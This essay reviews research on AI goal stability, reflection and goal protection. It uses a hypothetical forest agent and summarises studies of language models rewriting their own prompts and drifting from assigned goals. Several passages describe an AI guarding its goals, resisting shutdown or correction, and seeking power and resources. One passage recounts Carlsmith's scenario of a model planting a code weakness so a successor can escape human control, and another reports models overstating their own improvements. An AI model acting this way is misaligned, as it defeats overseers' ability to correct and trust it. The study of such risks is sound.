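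Mistakes tend to end reflection early, because the agent stays in any consistent state it reaches by accident. If each round of reflection had a 1% chance of dropping a value by mistake, and dropped values never returned, the agent would have a 63% chance of losing at least one value within 100 rounds.

One commenter suggested, as a safeguard, that reflection should not make a morality simpler, so that it develops like a growing body of law and doesn't shrink to something like the Ten Commandments. Another pointed out that this would forbid someone who has different moral rules for people of different races from adopting a single set for everyone, since that would make their morality simpler. A third denied that losing values is part of becoming consistent, arguing that a new morality that ignores an old value is inconsistent with the old morality, and that the agent could notice this and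 repair it. But the agent would have to keep some record of the old value and still care about matching it.

### The murder pill

An agent can also go wrong without making a mistake at any step. In a 2012 post, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still a pacifist, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

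Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five percentage points less reluctant. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he is comfortable with 90%. He takes five more, and the next Gandhi does the same. After 20 rounds, Gandhi has no reluctance left.

| What Gandhi does | Pills | Money | Reluctance left |
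|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every pill | 0 | $0 | 100% |
| Decides again after every five pills | 100 | $100 million | 0% |
| Stops for good after five pills | 5 | $5 million | 95% |

Each successive Gandhi approved of the change he was making, but the original Gandhi had already refused a single pill that would have had the same result as all hundred. If he can't control his later selves, he should treat taking the first pill as a choice to take all hundred, and refuse it. If he can make them stop, he does better to take five.

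Alexander suggests that Gandhi put a "Schelling fence" at 95%. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if it is otherwise arbitrary. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop at 95%. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill.

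People can keep to an arbitrary limit because of what would happen without it. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and they still do at 12:10. But if he decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, he is choosing between stopping then and probably playing all night, rather than between midnight and 12:10. The prospect of playing all night frightens him into going to bed.

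Gandhi at 95% can reason the same way, as long as he still dreads becoming a murderer. He would like to move the fence to 90%, but if he does, the next Gandhi can move it again. The less reluctant he is to murder, the less this worries him. He could also take his possessions back from the friend, or use the same trick to fix a new fence at 90%. A penalty works only while the later self still cares about what it would lose. The forest agent might tell the villagers to burn its seed store if its w ever fell below 380, but this would not deter it if it came to want only fences, because it would no longer care about the seed.

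Gandhi also knows exactly how much each pill will change him, but a reflecting agent doesn't know how much each step will change it. If the forest agent has a clean goal, it can set a sensible fence, because it can look up w and knows that its choice after a fire changes when w is about 286. A messy agent would have to limit something it can observe, such as hours spent reflecting or the number of upgrades it accepts. These are poor measures of how far its values have moved, because a single argument might change them more than a year of reading.

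A self-imposed limit that protects an agent's current values also blocks changes for the better. If Parfit's nobleman had been wrong about the peasants at 25 and realized it at 45, his document would still have given the land away.

### A copy that reflects and an original that can refuse

The forest agent could avoid binding itself by making a copy, letting the copy reflect for a year, and keeping a veto over the copy's conclusions. Some conclusions, such as the discovery of the birch nurse crop, are easy for the agent to check against its own U.

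A proposal to change the final goal is harder to handle, because the original must either judge it by U, and so refuse every such change, or hear the arguments that it created the copy to avoid hearing. Even looking at a future that the copy proposes may be risky. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that someone exploring a possible future world could become so enamoured of it that they overwrite any objections they had.

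The copy may also be a biased adviser. Once it has a new goal, it has a reason to want the original to share that goal, and so to choose its arguments carefully or leave out whatever would alarm the original. It might also resist if the original tries to switch it off.

Running several copies would help with some of these problems. Suppose chance alone decides whether reflection ends in caring about numbers or caring about variety, and the two are equally likely. Five copies that read the same books in different orders would all agree only one time in 16, so a shared conclusion is some evidence that the result isn't arbitrary. Running copies doesn't protect against an influence that affects them all equally, such as the logging firm's reports.

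### Changing slowly on purpose

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that fixed barriers will work for systems at or above human level. A system with both fixed and adaptable parts will often adapt around the fixed ones. It could also persuade, bribe or bargain with someone who can change them. A second AI set to guard the system would need good motives of its own. Goertzel would instead give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind aims to keep the top-level goals the same. Another, moderated goal evolution, lets them change, but only at a modest pace.

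His metagoals for stability rely on a theorem about repeated steps. Suppose F is a rule that turns the agent's present state into its next one, and d measures the distance between two states. If there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

then exactly one state is left unchanged by F, and repeated steps lead to it from any starting point. For example, suppose the forest agent revises w each year by the rule F(w) = 200 + w/2. An agent that starts at 100 moves to 250, then 325, then 362.5. An agent that starts at 700 moves to 550, then 475, then 437.5. Both approach 400, and each step halves the remaining distance.

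This can protect a goal from accidents. If the agent starts at 400 and a faulty upgrade lowers w to 300, the rule raises it to 350 and then 375. But the theorem guarantees that w ends up at 400 wherever it starts, so the agent that began with a w of 100 drifts from its original goal. An agent that wants to keep its present values therefore has to choose a rule that leaves them unchanged, which requires knowing what they are.

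The agent's actual changes must also satisfy the condition. Under the rule F(w) = 1.1w − 40, a w of 400 stays at 400, but a w of 390 falls to 389 and then to 387.9, and its gap from 400 keeps growing. Goertzel applies the theorem to probabilities over all the states a system might be in, where the condition is much harder to check, and he describes his proofs as rough sketches. For moderated evolution he also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that the process leaves some state unchanged but gives no general method for finding that state.

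Gradual changes can still add up to a large change, as they did when a hundred small upgrades took the forest agent's w below 286. Goertzel's more flexible versions also let the metagoal evolve, along with the measure of what counts as gradual. If the agent raised its own speed limit by a tenth each year, the limit would be more than ten times higher after 25 years. The agent would then be close to Gandhi's position, since the agent deciding how fast to change would no longer be the one that set the limit.

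Goertzel accepts that metagoals won't give absolute guarantees, but hopes they will strongly bias a system towards its makers' guidelines. He suggests a mixture that lets goals change gradually when the situation seems manageable and holds them steady when it is too uncertain. He also argues that a system that manages its goals this way will have to understand itself fairly well. An agent that forbids itself certain questions does not gain this self-understanding.

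### When the changed agent does not want to go back

A trial period, an alternative to these limits, faces Salib's objection to backups, that a successor with new goals would not want to go back. Suppose the forest agent plans to reflect for a year and then restore its old w of 400, but by then its w is 250. By its new values, going back would mean planting mixed wood worth 9,750 after a fire instead of spruces worth 10,250.

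Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to drug addiction, which they describe as a spiral of changes to oneself that reinforce each other. Some people take a step through foolishness, error or preference, and are never willing or able to turn back. Many people with addictions want to stop because some of their earlier values survive. An agent that changed its goal completely would have no earlier values left to give it a reason to change back.

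The forest agent could put the villagers in charge of the restoration and give them the only copy of its old goal. This works if they can still overrule the agent after a year and it can't talk them out of doing so. The villagers may also have changed their minds by then, because the agent would have spent the year explaining to them why it had come to prefer spruce.

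## Which motivations favour reflection and which avoid it

Whether the forest agent should limit its reflection depends on what kind of goal it has and how firmly it holds it. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor discusses a similar choice for people who are unsure of their moral views. Most of his account also applies to any agent deciding how far to trust its later conclusions.

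### Reflection environments and strategies

Gloor distinguishes the reflection environment, which is the set of options open to a person, from the reflection strategy, which is how the person uses them. His favourite environment is something like a comfortable house by a lake, with the outside world on pause. A superintelligent adviser answers questions while favouring particular values as little as possible. The person can run experiments on copies of herself, for example to find out what she would value if she had read Derek Parfit after the LessWrong forum instead of before, and she can let one of the copies make the final decision. At the end, she or the copy has to give the adviser a precise statement of values, which Gloor counts as her idealized values.

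Other environments leave the person much less control. In one, the adviser writes a list of yes-or-no questions and the answers sort people into types, like a personality quiz. Although its designers could reliably rule out fanatical results, Gloor suspects that many people, himself included, would refuse it because they would not understand the process well enough to control where it led.

Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reasoner guards some of her opinions, which Gloor calls convictions, against drift. An open-minded reasoner tries to learn as much as possible before favouring any view, and defers to whatever conclusion she will reach by reflecting. The same person can be conservative on one question and open-minded on another. She might be sure that she wants to help others, and trust no elaborate procedure to settle that better than she can,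 but leave open how to weigh the creation of new people.

Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for most people. Even a completely open-minded person has to make judgment calls to set up a reflection procedure, so her open-mindedness isn't as safe or as free of commitments as it may seem. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her conclusions, and if she brings friends, they will influence her. If she enhances her mind, she has to decide whether to trust the enhanced version. Without competition for status, she might think more carefully, or she might adopt extreme values that could never motivate her in ordinary life. And since the world is on pause and nobody needs rescuing, she may lose interest in a cause she would otherwise have devoted her life to. If she is competent to make these choices before she starts, Gloor sees no reason why she can't also form some moral convictions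 then.

The process also has dangers. Someone who began by studying pleasure might spend centuries in pleasant simulations and forget her ideals. Attackers might simulate her reflection to find ways of influencing it. A search for persuasive arguments might find one that persuades only because of a quirk in human minds. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and might feel they had been convinced of a moral theory about candy. He thinks people's intuitions are probably more reliable on familiar moral questions than on how to design such experiments. He is unsure how much weight the dangers deserve, since a careful enough person could avoid them. Human fallibility is also a reason for people to distrust their current convictions.

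The conservative extreme suits only someone who already understands the options well. Intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them, so people today should expect to be missing something too. Gloor adds that some thinkers made a lot of moral progress without later knowledge. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, for example, Jeremy Bentham called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women.

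Even an open-minded strategy has to become more conservative over time, because it has to end with a statement of values. If there were objective moral facts, a person could keep her options open until she saw the answer. Gloor thinks there probably aren't, because ideas such as "doing good impartially" have several equally defensible interpretations. In that case there is no obviously right moment to start forming convictions, and someone who waits for the answer to become clear may wait forever. The forest agent is in this position if nothing about it determines w, and it will eventually have to choose a number for w however much it reads about birds and carbon.

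A commenter on the post did not see how he could form convictions. He was confused about consciousness and other subjects that bear on morality, and he expected technology to improve his thinking. If he later heard a persuasive argument against a conviction, he would presumably change his mind, unless he somehow blocked such arguments, which might damage his whole system of beliefs. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than strong confidence that one won't change one's mind, together with a special concern not to change it for reasons one wouldn't endorse. He agreed that questions about consciousness could wait, but he thought the question of how far to live for others and how far for oneself was urgent, and he doubted that future discoveries would make it much easier.

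Gloor also lists good and bad reasons for each strategy. A person has a good reason to form convictions early if she can't help it and understands rival views well enough to pass for one of their supporters. Another good reason is that her views matter too much to her to expose them to a process in which she couldn't protect them. Believing that every rational agent must have a precise utility function is a bad reason. Deferring to reflection makes sense for someone who has tried to form opinions and is still unsure, but not for someone who has never tried, because she may always feel unready and take this as a sign that it is too early to start.

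### Six kinds of motivation

The table applies this to six kinds of agent, separating reflection on means, on the content of a goal, and on ends. An agent restricts a kind of reflection when its present values give it a reason to. This does not mean that rationality requires the restriction, and Southan and colleagues would deny that it does.

| Motivation | Pays for reflection on | Restricts | What would change this |
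|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, fully known goal | Means | Reflection on ends, if it could corrupt the goal | A discovery that leaves part of the goal undefined |
| Fixed goal, uncertain content | Means and content | Reflection on ends | Becoming sure of the goal, or finding that nothing determines it |
| Indirectly specified goal | Means, content and ends | Anything that distorts the process the goal refers to | The process giving an answer, or different answers on different runs |
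| Several competing drives | Means, and compromises between the drives | Reflection that the drive in control would lose from | A settlement, or one drive winning |
| Strong attachment to present convictions | Means, and gaps between the convictions | Reflection on the convictions | Learning that it had overlooked important options |
| Concern only for the near term | Means that pay off quickly | Nothing | A longer horizon |

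#### Agents with a fixed goal

If the forest agent knows that its w is 400, it has a good reason to study soils but none to study its own goal. Reflecting on ends would waste a clean agent's time but would not be dangerous, because the agent would judge any alternative by U. A ban on such reflection is worthwhile only for an agent whose reasoning might damage its goal.

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to reflect on what it is, as long as the risk to that goal is low enough. The agent would stop reflecting once it was sure enough. But being unsure of a goal does not make an agent more willing to let someone change it. Carlsmith compares this to people who are uncertain about morality but would still refuse to let anyone brainwash them.

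An agent with an indirectly specified goal can reflect further. Suppose the forest agent's goal is to manage the valley in whatever way it would endorse after reflection. When it asks whether it should care about forests at all, it is asking about the content of its goal as well as about ends. It still has reason to protect its reflection from distortion, because if a logging firm slants the reports it reads, it will reach a conclusion that its goal does not refer to. It also has no more reason to stop caring about the result of its reflection than the clean agent has to stop caring about U.

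The process need not be the agent's own reflection. Gloor mentions HCH, a proposal in which people in boxes break questions into smaller ones and answer them, and the result stands for an idealized judgment. An answer to the forum post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* describes a robot that tries to learn what humans would want its goal to be, a design it credits to Stuart Russell and others. The robot is 95% sure that fetching coffee is worth 1, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it misunderstands people so badly that fetching coffee would be as bad as human extinction (−10²⁵). The expected value of fetching the coffee is about −5 × 10²³, so the robot doesn't fetch it and looks for a safe way to learn more. Thinking harder about its own goals would not help it much, because the evidence it needs is about people.

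According to the answer, such a robot should also be more cautious the more actions it compares. If it searches 10,000 actions for the one with the highest estimated value, it will probably pick one whose value it has overestimated. It should instead rank each action by a value it is 99.99% sure the action exceeds.

An agent whose goal is specified indirectly, as the result of a process of reflection, will eventually have a fixed, known goal if that process gives an answer. If different runs give different answers, its goal has no definite content, and it has to choose one of the answers or fall back on whatever else it cares about.

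#### Agents with competing drives

People often avoid thinking about something because one of their desires would lose out if they did. A man who enjoys gambling but also wants to buy a house may never add up his losses.

Suppose the forest agent has two planners instead of a single U, and they take turns controlling its drones. One scores the valley by its birds and the other by the straightness of its rows. Each pulls up some of what the other planted, and each expects a score of 40 out of 100. They could agree on rows on the valley floor and a wild wood on the slopes, which would give them 60 each. Or the agent could reflect on its ends until one planner had sole control, which would give the winner 100 and the loser 0.

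If the bird planner has a probability q of winning, it expects 100q from reflection and the row planner expects 100(1 − q). Both expect more than 40 only if q is between 0.4 and 0.6, and in that range neither expects as much as the 60 it would get from the settlement. If q is above 0.6, the bird planner prefers reflection to the settlement, and the row planner would block reflection if it could. So the agent has a clear reason to look for compromises, but whether it reflects on its ends may depend on which planner controls the drones at the time.

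Another answer to the same post describes an agent whose parts would prefer to give way to other parts under certain conditions. If the row planner's own standard required it to give up control whenever straight rows harmed the soil, it would not need to block an investigation of the soil.

#### Agents attached to their convictions

Gloor compares possible moral views to mountains. Someone who sees only fog has a reason to wait until it clears, and someone who sees several mountains but has no favourite loses nothing by looking for longer. But someone who has already found her mountain would lose something by going back to treating them all alike. Gloor thinks this loss would be as bad as missing the true morality, if there were one, because her motivation would be the same in either case.

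*A principled conservative impulse* makes the more general point that nobody can question everything at once, because they would have nothing left to judge by. This is a reason to hold some convictions fixed at any given time, but it doesn't favour any particular ones. The forest agent could judge its concern for birds by its concern for old trees this year and do the reverse next year. After enough years, it might have replaced both without ever questioning everything at once.

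An attached agent can still reflect on anything its convictions leave open. If it is determined to keep a valley's old trees, for example, it can investigate what to plant between them. It should also reconsider its convictions if it learns that it had a poor view of the options, like someone who sees a few separate hills and doesn't realise that they are the edge of a single mountain.

#### Agents that care only about the near term

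Suppose an agent loses 5 units of value by reflecting now but improves the wood by 1 unit every year afterwards, and it gives each year γ times the weight of the year before. The later gains add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 5 only if γ is above about 0.83. They are worth 19 to an agent with a γ of 0.95, but only 1 to an agent with a γ of 0.5. The same calculation applies to protecting the goal. If installing a lock on its utility function lost the agent 5 units now and prevented a loss of 1 every year afterwards, only agents with a γ above about 0.83 would install it.

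An agent that cares only about today would not spend resources examining its long-term goals or guarding them. It also would not resist reflection on those goals if someone else supplied the resources and the results came tomorrow.

### Why an agent would have a fixed goal

Half of the profiles assume a fixed goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions this assumption. The post criticises a picture in which an advanced AI has many abilities that serve particular subgoals, such as working out what people are thinking, and a "wrapper" around them that pursues one final goal. Nothing inside the wrapper can change that goal. nostalgebraist agrees that an AI built like this would avoid influences that might modify its goal, but this does not explain why an AI would be built like this. An AI might instead be unsure about morality and open to persuasion,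 as nostalgebraist is.

One answer is that unstable goals tend to become stable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the human and the werewolf want very different things. Once the human Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, since both would prefer that to undoing each other's work every month. Both would rather have one stable goal, although they disagree about which.

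This argument works only if each version cares about what happens after it is gone, and at least one can bind the other or make a deal with it. A werewolf that cared only about tonight would have no reason to make a deal. People also live with conflicting aims for decades, perhaps because no part of them is strong enough to control the rest.

Another answer is that a learning system has many values instead of one true set, that different situations bring out different ones, and that unfamiliar situations require new ones. For example, a woman with everyday values such as "don't steal" and "be nice" has to choose a charity. Her values don't help much, so she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that she should produce as much happiness as possible. It gives her an answer about charities, but it also applies to situations that her old values already covered. She looks for cases where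 the two disagree, and each time she changes the new principle, limits where it applies, or rejects it. She may end up with a modified version, such as one that judges general rules instead of single acts.

According to this answer, any system that can acquire values will probably do something similar. If so, reflection on ends would be a normal part of learning and fairly conservative, because the agent would test each new value against its old ones. The answer includes no experimental evidence for this. The test can also fail, as it did for the honest utilitarian.

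The dispute matters less for the table if agents acquire fixed goals over time. A trained system could begin with competing drives and reach a fixed goal only after one drive came to dominate or several were combined. One of the answers suggests that the first very powerful AIs probably won't have a single final goal, but sufficiently advanced ones will. It also suggests that an AI whose parts trade with each other, as in a market, might never need one. If many agents start with competing drives, how they reflect early on may matter more than how well they later protect the resulting goal.

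### Agents that do not mind which goals survive

Some agents might care very little whether their goals last. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses several when he asks why one AI model might help a later model gain power even though training will give the later model its own goals.

An earlier model may expect a later one with a similar design and similar training data to share its goal, and so see no need to preserve its own copy. Carlsmith finds this possibility one of the more worrying ones, although he notes that differences in training might make the models' goals diverge. In the valley, the forest agent could accept a faulty upgrade more calmly if it expected the villagers to replace it with another program whose w was also about 400. But this would not make reflection safer, because if similar programs reflected in similar ways, the same arguments might lead them all away from 400.

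The models might also make a deal. In Carlsmith's example, an earlier model leaves a weakness in some code that a later model can use to escape human control, and the later model repays it by serving the earlier model's goals to some extent. An agent could use a similar arrangement to insure itself against its own reflection. In the earlier example, the forest agent was 60% sure of its goal, and it reflected only if the chance of corruption, d, was below 0.35. Suppose that a corrupted version would still spend 30% of its effort on the old goal. Reflection is then worth

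100(1 − d) + 30d − 5

which is more than 60 if d is below 0.5.

The corrupted agent would have to keep this promise after it had stopped caring about the old goal. Carlsmith describes two ways this might work. An AI could build a commitment into its own code that others can check, or it could follow a decision theory that leads it to honour a deal because an earlier agent relied on it to. He thinks it is a strong assumption that neural networks only somewhat more capable than people could change themselves in this way and read each other's commitments.

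Finally, an AI might want its own survival or power whatever values it ends up with, or want AIs as a group to prosper. Such an agent could reflect on almost everything else without fear, since the future it wants does not depend on its other goals. But it would avoid reflection that might lead it to give up that goal.

Carlsmith sees no particular reason to expect AIs to have this goal. The usual argument for goal protection applies to almost any long-term goal, but this argument requires a quite specific one. He mentions that people work for their future selves even though they expect their goals to change, but would not if they expected to become murderers. He also speculates that an AI might learn to cooperate with later versions of itself if it had to keep pursuing its objectives while training altered it. He warns against drawing strong conclusions about AIs from how people behave.

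### Resources for reflecting and resources for guarding

Reflection takes time, computing power and safety from interruption, so an agent that wants to reflect has a reason to acquire them. The reflection Gloor describes, with an adviser and simulated copies, would take far more of these resources than any person has. An agent that avoids reflection lacks this reason but may still want resources to protect its goal.

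Suppose the forest agent has no doubts about its goal, but each year there is a 2% chance that someone will tamper with it. The agent's wood will be worth 100 if its goal is unchanged in 30 years and 0 otherwise. The goal has a 55% chance of lasting that long. Guards who halve the yearly risk would raise that to 74%, so the agent should pay up to about 19 for them, whereas reflection cost only 5 in the earlier example. An agent that never reflects might therefore want more resources, and more control over the people around it, than one that reflects and faces no threats.

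Refusing to reflect takes little effort, because the agent only has to leave certain questions alone. Defending against threats from others takes more, but the agent would face those threats even if it did reflect. Refusing can make them worse if the agent also turns down new knowledge and upgrades to keep its goal safe, because it may then fall behind its rivals and need more protection.

The agent with a fixed and fully known goal has only the guarding motive, though it may also want resources for planting trees. The agent attached to its convictions also has only the guarding motive, except where it wants to fill the gaps between them. If the forest agent is unsure of its goal, it has both the guarding motive and a motive to gather resources for reflection, but the second weakens as it becomes surer.

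Both motives are probably strongest in an agent with an indirectly specified goal. It doesn't yet know what it will want, so it has reason to keep its options open and collect things that are useful for almost any purpose. Carlsmith imagines an AI reasoning that, whatever it values, it will probably do better if it avoids modification and looks for chances to gain freedom, resources and power. The agent also has to protect a long process of reflection from anyone who might want to influence the result.

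Competing drives can make an agent seek resources even if it has no settled goal. Each of the two planners has a reason to seek control of the drones, and they waste seed and labour by undoing each other's planting. A settlement would end this waste, though the agreed goal might then need guarding. According to one answer to nostalgebraist's post, a mind that kept changing what it pursued would still seek most of the means useful for nearly any goal. Another answer expresses the hope, which it calls a "technical miracle", that AIs without clear goals might, like people, want to reflect for a long time before doing anything drastic with the universe. Such AIs would still want to master manufacturing in the meantime.

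Only the agent that cares solely about the near term lacks both motives. It might still seize resources it could use today, but it would not save them for later reflection or use them to protect its future goals. Other agents can lack both motives on a particular question. If the forest agent wanted the valley wooded but did not care how many species grew there, it would have no reason to work out a w or to guard one. Gloor sees nothing wrong with leaving some of one's values undefined in this way, as long as one understands the choice.

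However, a near-term agent may not stay near-term, because it has no reason to protect its lack of concern for the future. If a visitor offered to plant one more tree today in exchange for giving the agent a long-term goal tomorrow, the agent would accept. Once it had the new goal, it would have reason to protect it and, if the visitor had stated it vaguely, to find out what it meant.

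## What language models do when they can examine or rewrite their goals

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of human writing, and further training then shapes how they respond. Developers also steer them with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model reads before a conversation begins. A model that can edit its own system prompt can do, in a small way, what the forest agent does when it rewrites itself.

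### Six models editing their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, hold test conversations with a copy of itself that followed the draft, and then adopt or reject it. After adopting a draft, the model left a note for the next version, which went through the same steps. A run ended when the model declared that no further change would help, or after 20 versions.

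The models worked under three instructions. One gave them no goal, one told them to make themselves happier, and one told them to make themselves better, with "better" left for them to define. All three made clear that stopping was acceptable. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for 54 runs in total.

| Model | Stopped: no goal | Stopped: happier | Stopped: better | Stopped: all runs | Own drafts rejected |
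|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 3.6% |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. The two Claude models usually stopped within a few versions. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still had not stopped. With only three runs in each cell, one different result would change a rate by 33 percentage points, so the order of the models is more reliable than the percentages.

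The Claude models stopped because their tests had found nothing to fix. After trying 19 scenarios, one Opus run reported no clear failures and added that "recognizing when to stop is itself an important capability." Opus also described making further changes without evidence of a problem as "dishonest", and in several runs it asked whether it was improving things or "rearranging deck chairs". In terms of the earlier calculation, the models expected too little gain from another round. A model that cared about keeping its values might stop because another rewrite could change them, but none of the reasons Stroganov quotes is of this kind.

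Some models replaced themselves quite freely. When Gemini-3 Pro tried to make itself happier, it wrote a series of characters, each finding fault with the one before. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and does not grow, and later versions brought both characters back. GPT-4o began one happiness run by noting that, as an AI, it did not feel emotions as people do. By version 10 its prompt no longer mentioned AI, and it ended with "I find deep joy". An agent that guarded its present description of itself would probably have objected at some point.

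But these models risked little by rewriting their system prompts, because a new prompt does not alter a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Every version was the same trained model with different instructions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do if a rewrite could change its weights. The models were also following an instruction that invited them to change, and the instruction about becoming better included a question about which values they wanted to preserve or enhance.

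### Lasting words and doubtful improvements

Every model's prompts included honesty, clarity and curiosity in at least five of its nine runs, usually from the first version. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sonnet tended to lose words by shortening its prompts, and one of its happiness runs ended with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini tended to replace one set of words with another.

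Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any system prompt or rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers slightly more than the other models' answers. So the values probably came from training, and the rewriting mostly put them into words. The values may have lasted through the rewrites because the same trained model wrote every version.

These results concern only what the prompts contained, and a model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt without becoming or remaining honest. The study's only test of behaviour was a blind comparison of answers in the runs about becoming better. Stroganov took questions the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers under an old prompt and under its replacement. A judge chose between the answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison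 counted as showing no difference.

GPT-4o's new prompts made no detectable difference in any of 20 comparisons. Grok-4's made no detectable difference in 12 of 20, did better in four and did worse in four. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones in eight of 18 comparisons and better in three. Opus did best, with seven wins in 10, but five of those came from its first prompt, which was compared only with no prompt. Each model judged its own prompts, following the old prompt in one test and no prompt in another. The comparisons can therefore show whether a model detected a difference in its answers, but not whether the answers were better by anyone else's standard.

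The models that did not stop also misjudged their gains. GPT-4o described one new version as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly replaced labels, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and found none in which a model considered whether a result from a single test conversation might be luck. An agent that stops when another round is no longer worthwhile has to estimate the gain from that round, and one that overestimates it as badly as GPT-4o did could go on reflecting indefinitely.

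### Whether the answers fit one set of preferences

Whether a language model has a goal to protect depends partly on whether its preferences are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests this by sampling a model's preferences separately and checking whether together they are consistent with a utility function. The preferences were highly consistent, and more so in larger models. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of the values troubled them, including cases in which a model valued itself above people.

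If a model ranks outcomes consistently, its ranking could include outcomes in which someone changes its values, and it might prefer those in which nobody does. But stating this preference is very different from acting on it. Models learn from text by people whose views are mostly consistent, so their answers might be consistent too, even if the preferences behind those answers had little effect on what the models did in a long task. Stating a preference against change also does not prevent the change. In the same research, training a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly reduced its political biases, and the effect carried over to new situations.

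### Goals that give way under pressure

Other experiments test whether a model keeps a goal when its surroundings push it towards a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. The agents then read news of rival funds' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions, which pushed them towards the opposite goal, such as maximising profit. No message directly told an agent to change its goal.

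The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal without pressure, and φ_e is the share with pressure. If the agent invested 80% of its budget this way without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2. Drift in the other direction counted as zero.

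When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", reduced drift in every case. The messages that caused the most drift appealed to values that the models' training had encouraged, for example by suggesting that higher profits would help pension funds.

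The goals came from a prompt, so this may not be value drift in the sense of losing a final goal. An agent that abandoned profit for lower emissions may have been acting on a preference it already had from training. The larger drift toward lower emissions would fit this explanation, but Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the messages in the two versions differed in strength.

In a second test, an agent whose real goal was to lower emissions had to pursue profit for a while to serve that goal, then notice when to switch back. This comes close to testing whether a means becomes an end. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying stocks that served its emissions goal even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). In general, the agents were worse at selling the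 shares they had bought for profit than at choosing new ones.

Length alone does not seem to explain the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most drift scores fell sharply. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that the models copied the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The experiment does not involve reflection on ends, since nobody asked the agents whether profit or emissions mattered more.

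#### Drift passed from one agent to another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund simulation with newer models from several companies. Their score, which they calculated at each step, was

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (share in the right stocks − share in the wrong stocks)

so it runs from 0, when the whole budget serves the assigned goal, to 1, when all of it serves the other one. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted.

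The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had another model take over with the full record of its work. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh, mostly kept drifting the same way. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test that also required the agent to switch goals, most models could name the right goal and spent new money on it, but kept the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero drift within ten steps.

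This matters for an agent that hands its work to a successor. The forest agent's successor might have an exact copy of U and still clear the fallen trunks because it reads in the record that its predecessor always did. Instructing it to follow U may not prevent this. When Menon and colleagues put contradictory goals in the system prompt and a user's message, Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the system prompt, yet it was one of the models that inherited drift. Preliminary tests in which the agent ranks patients in a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

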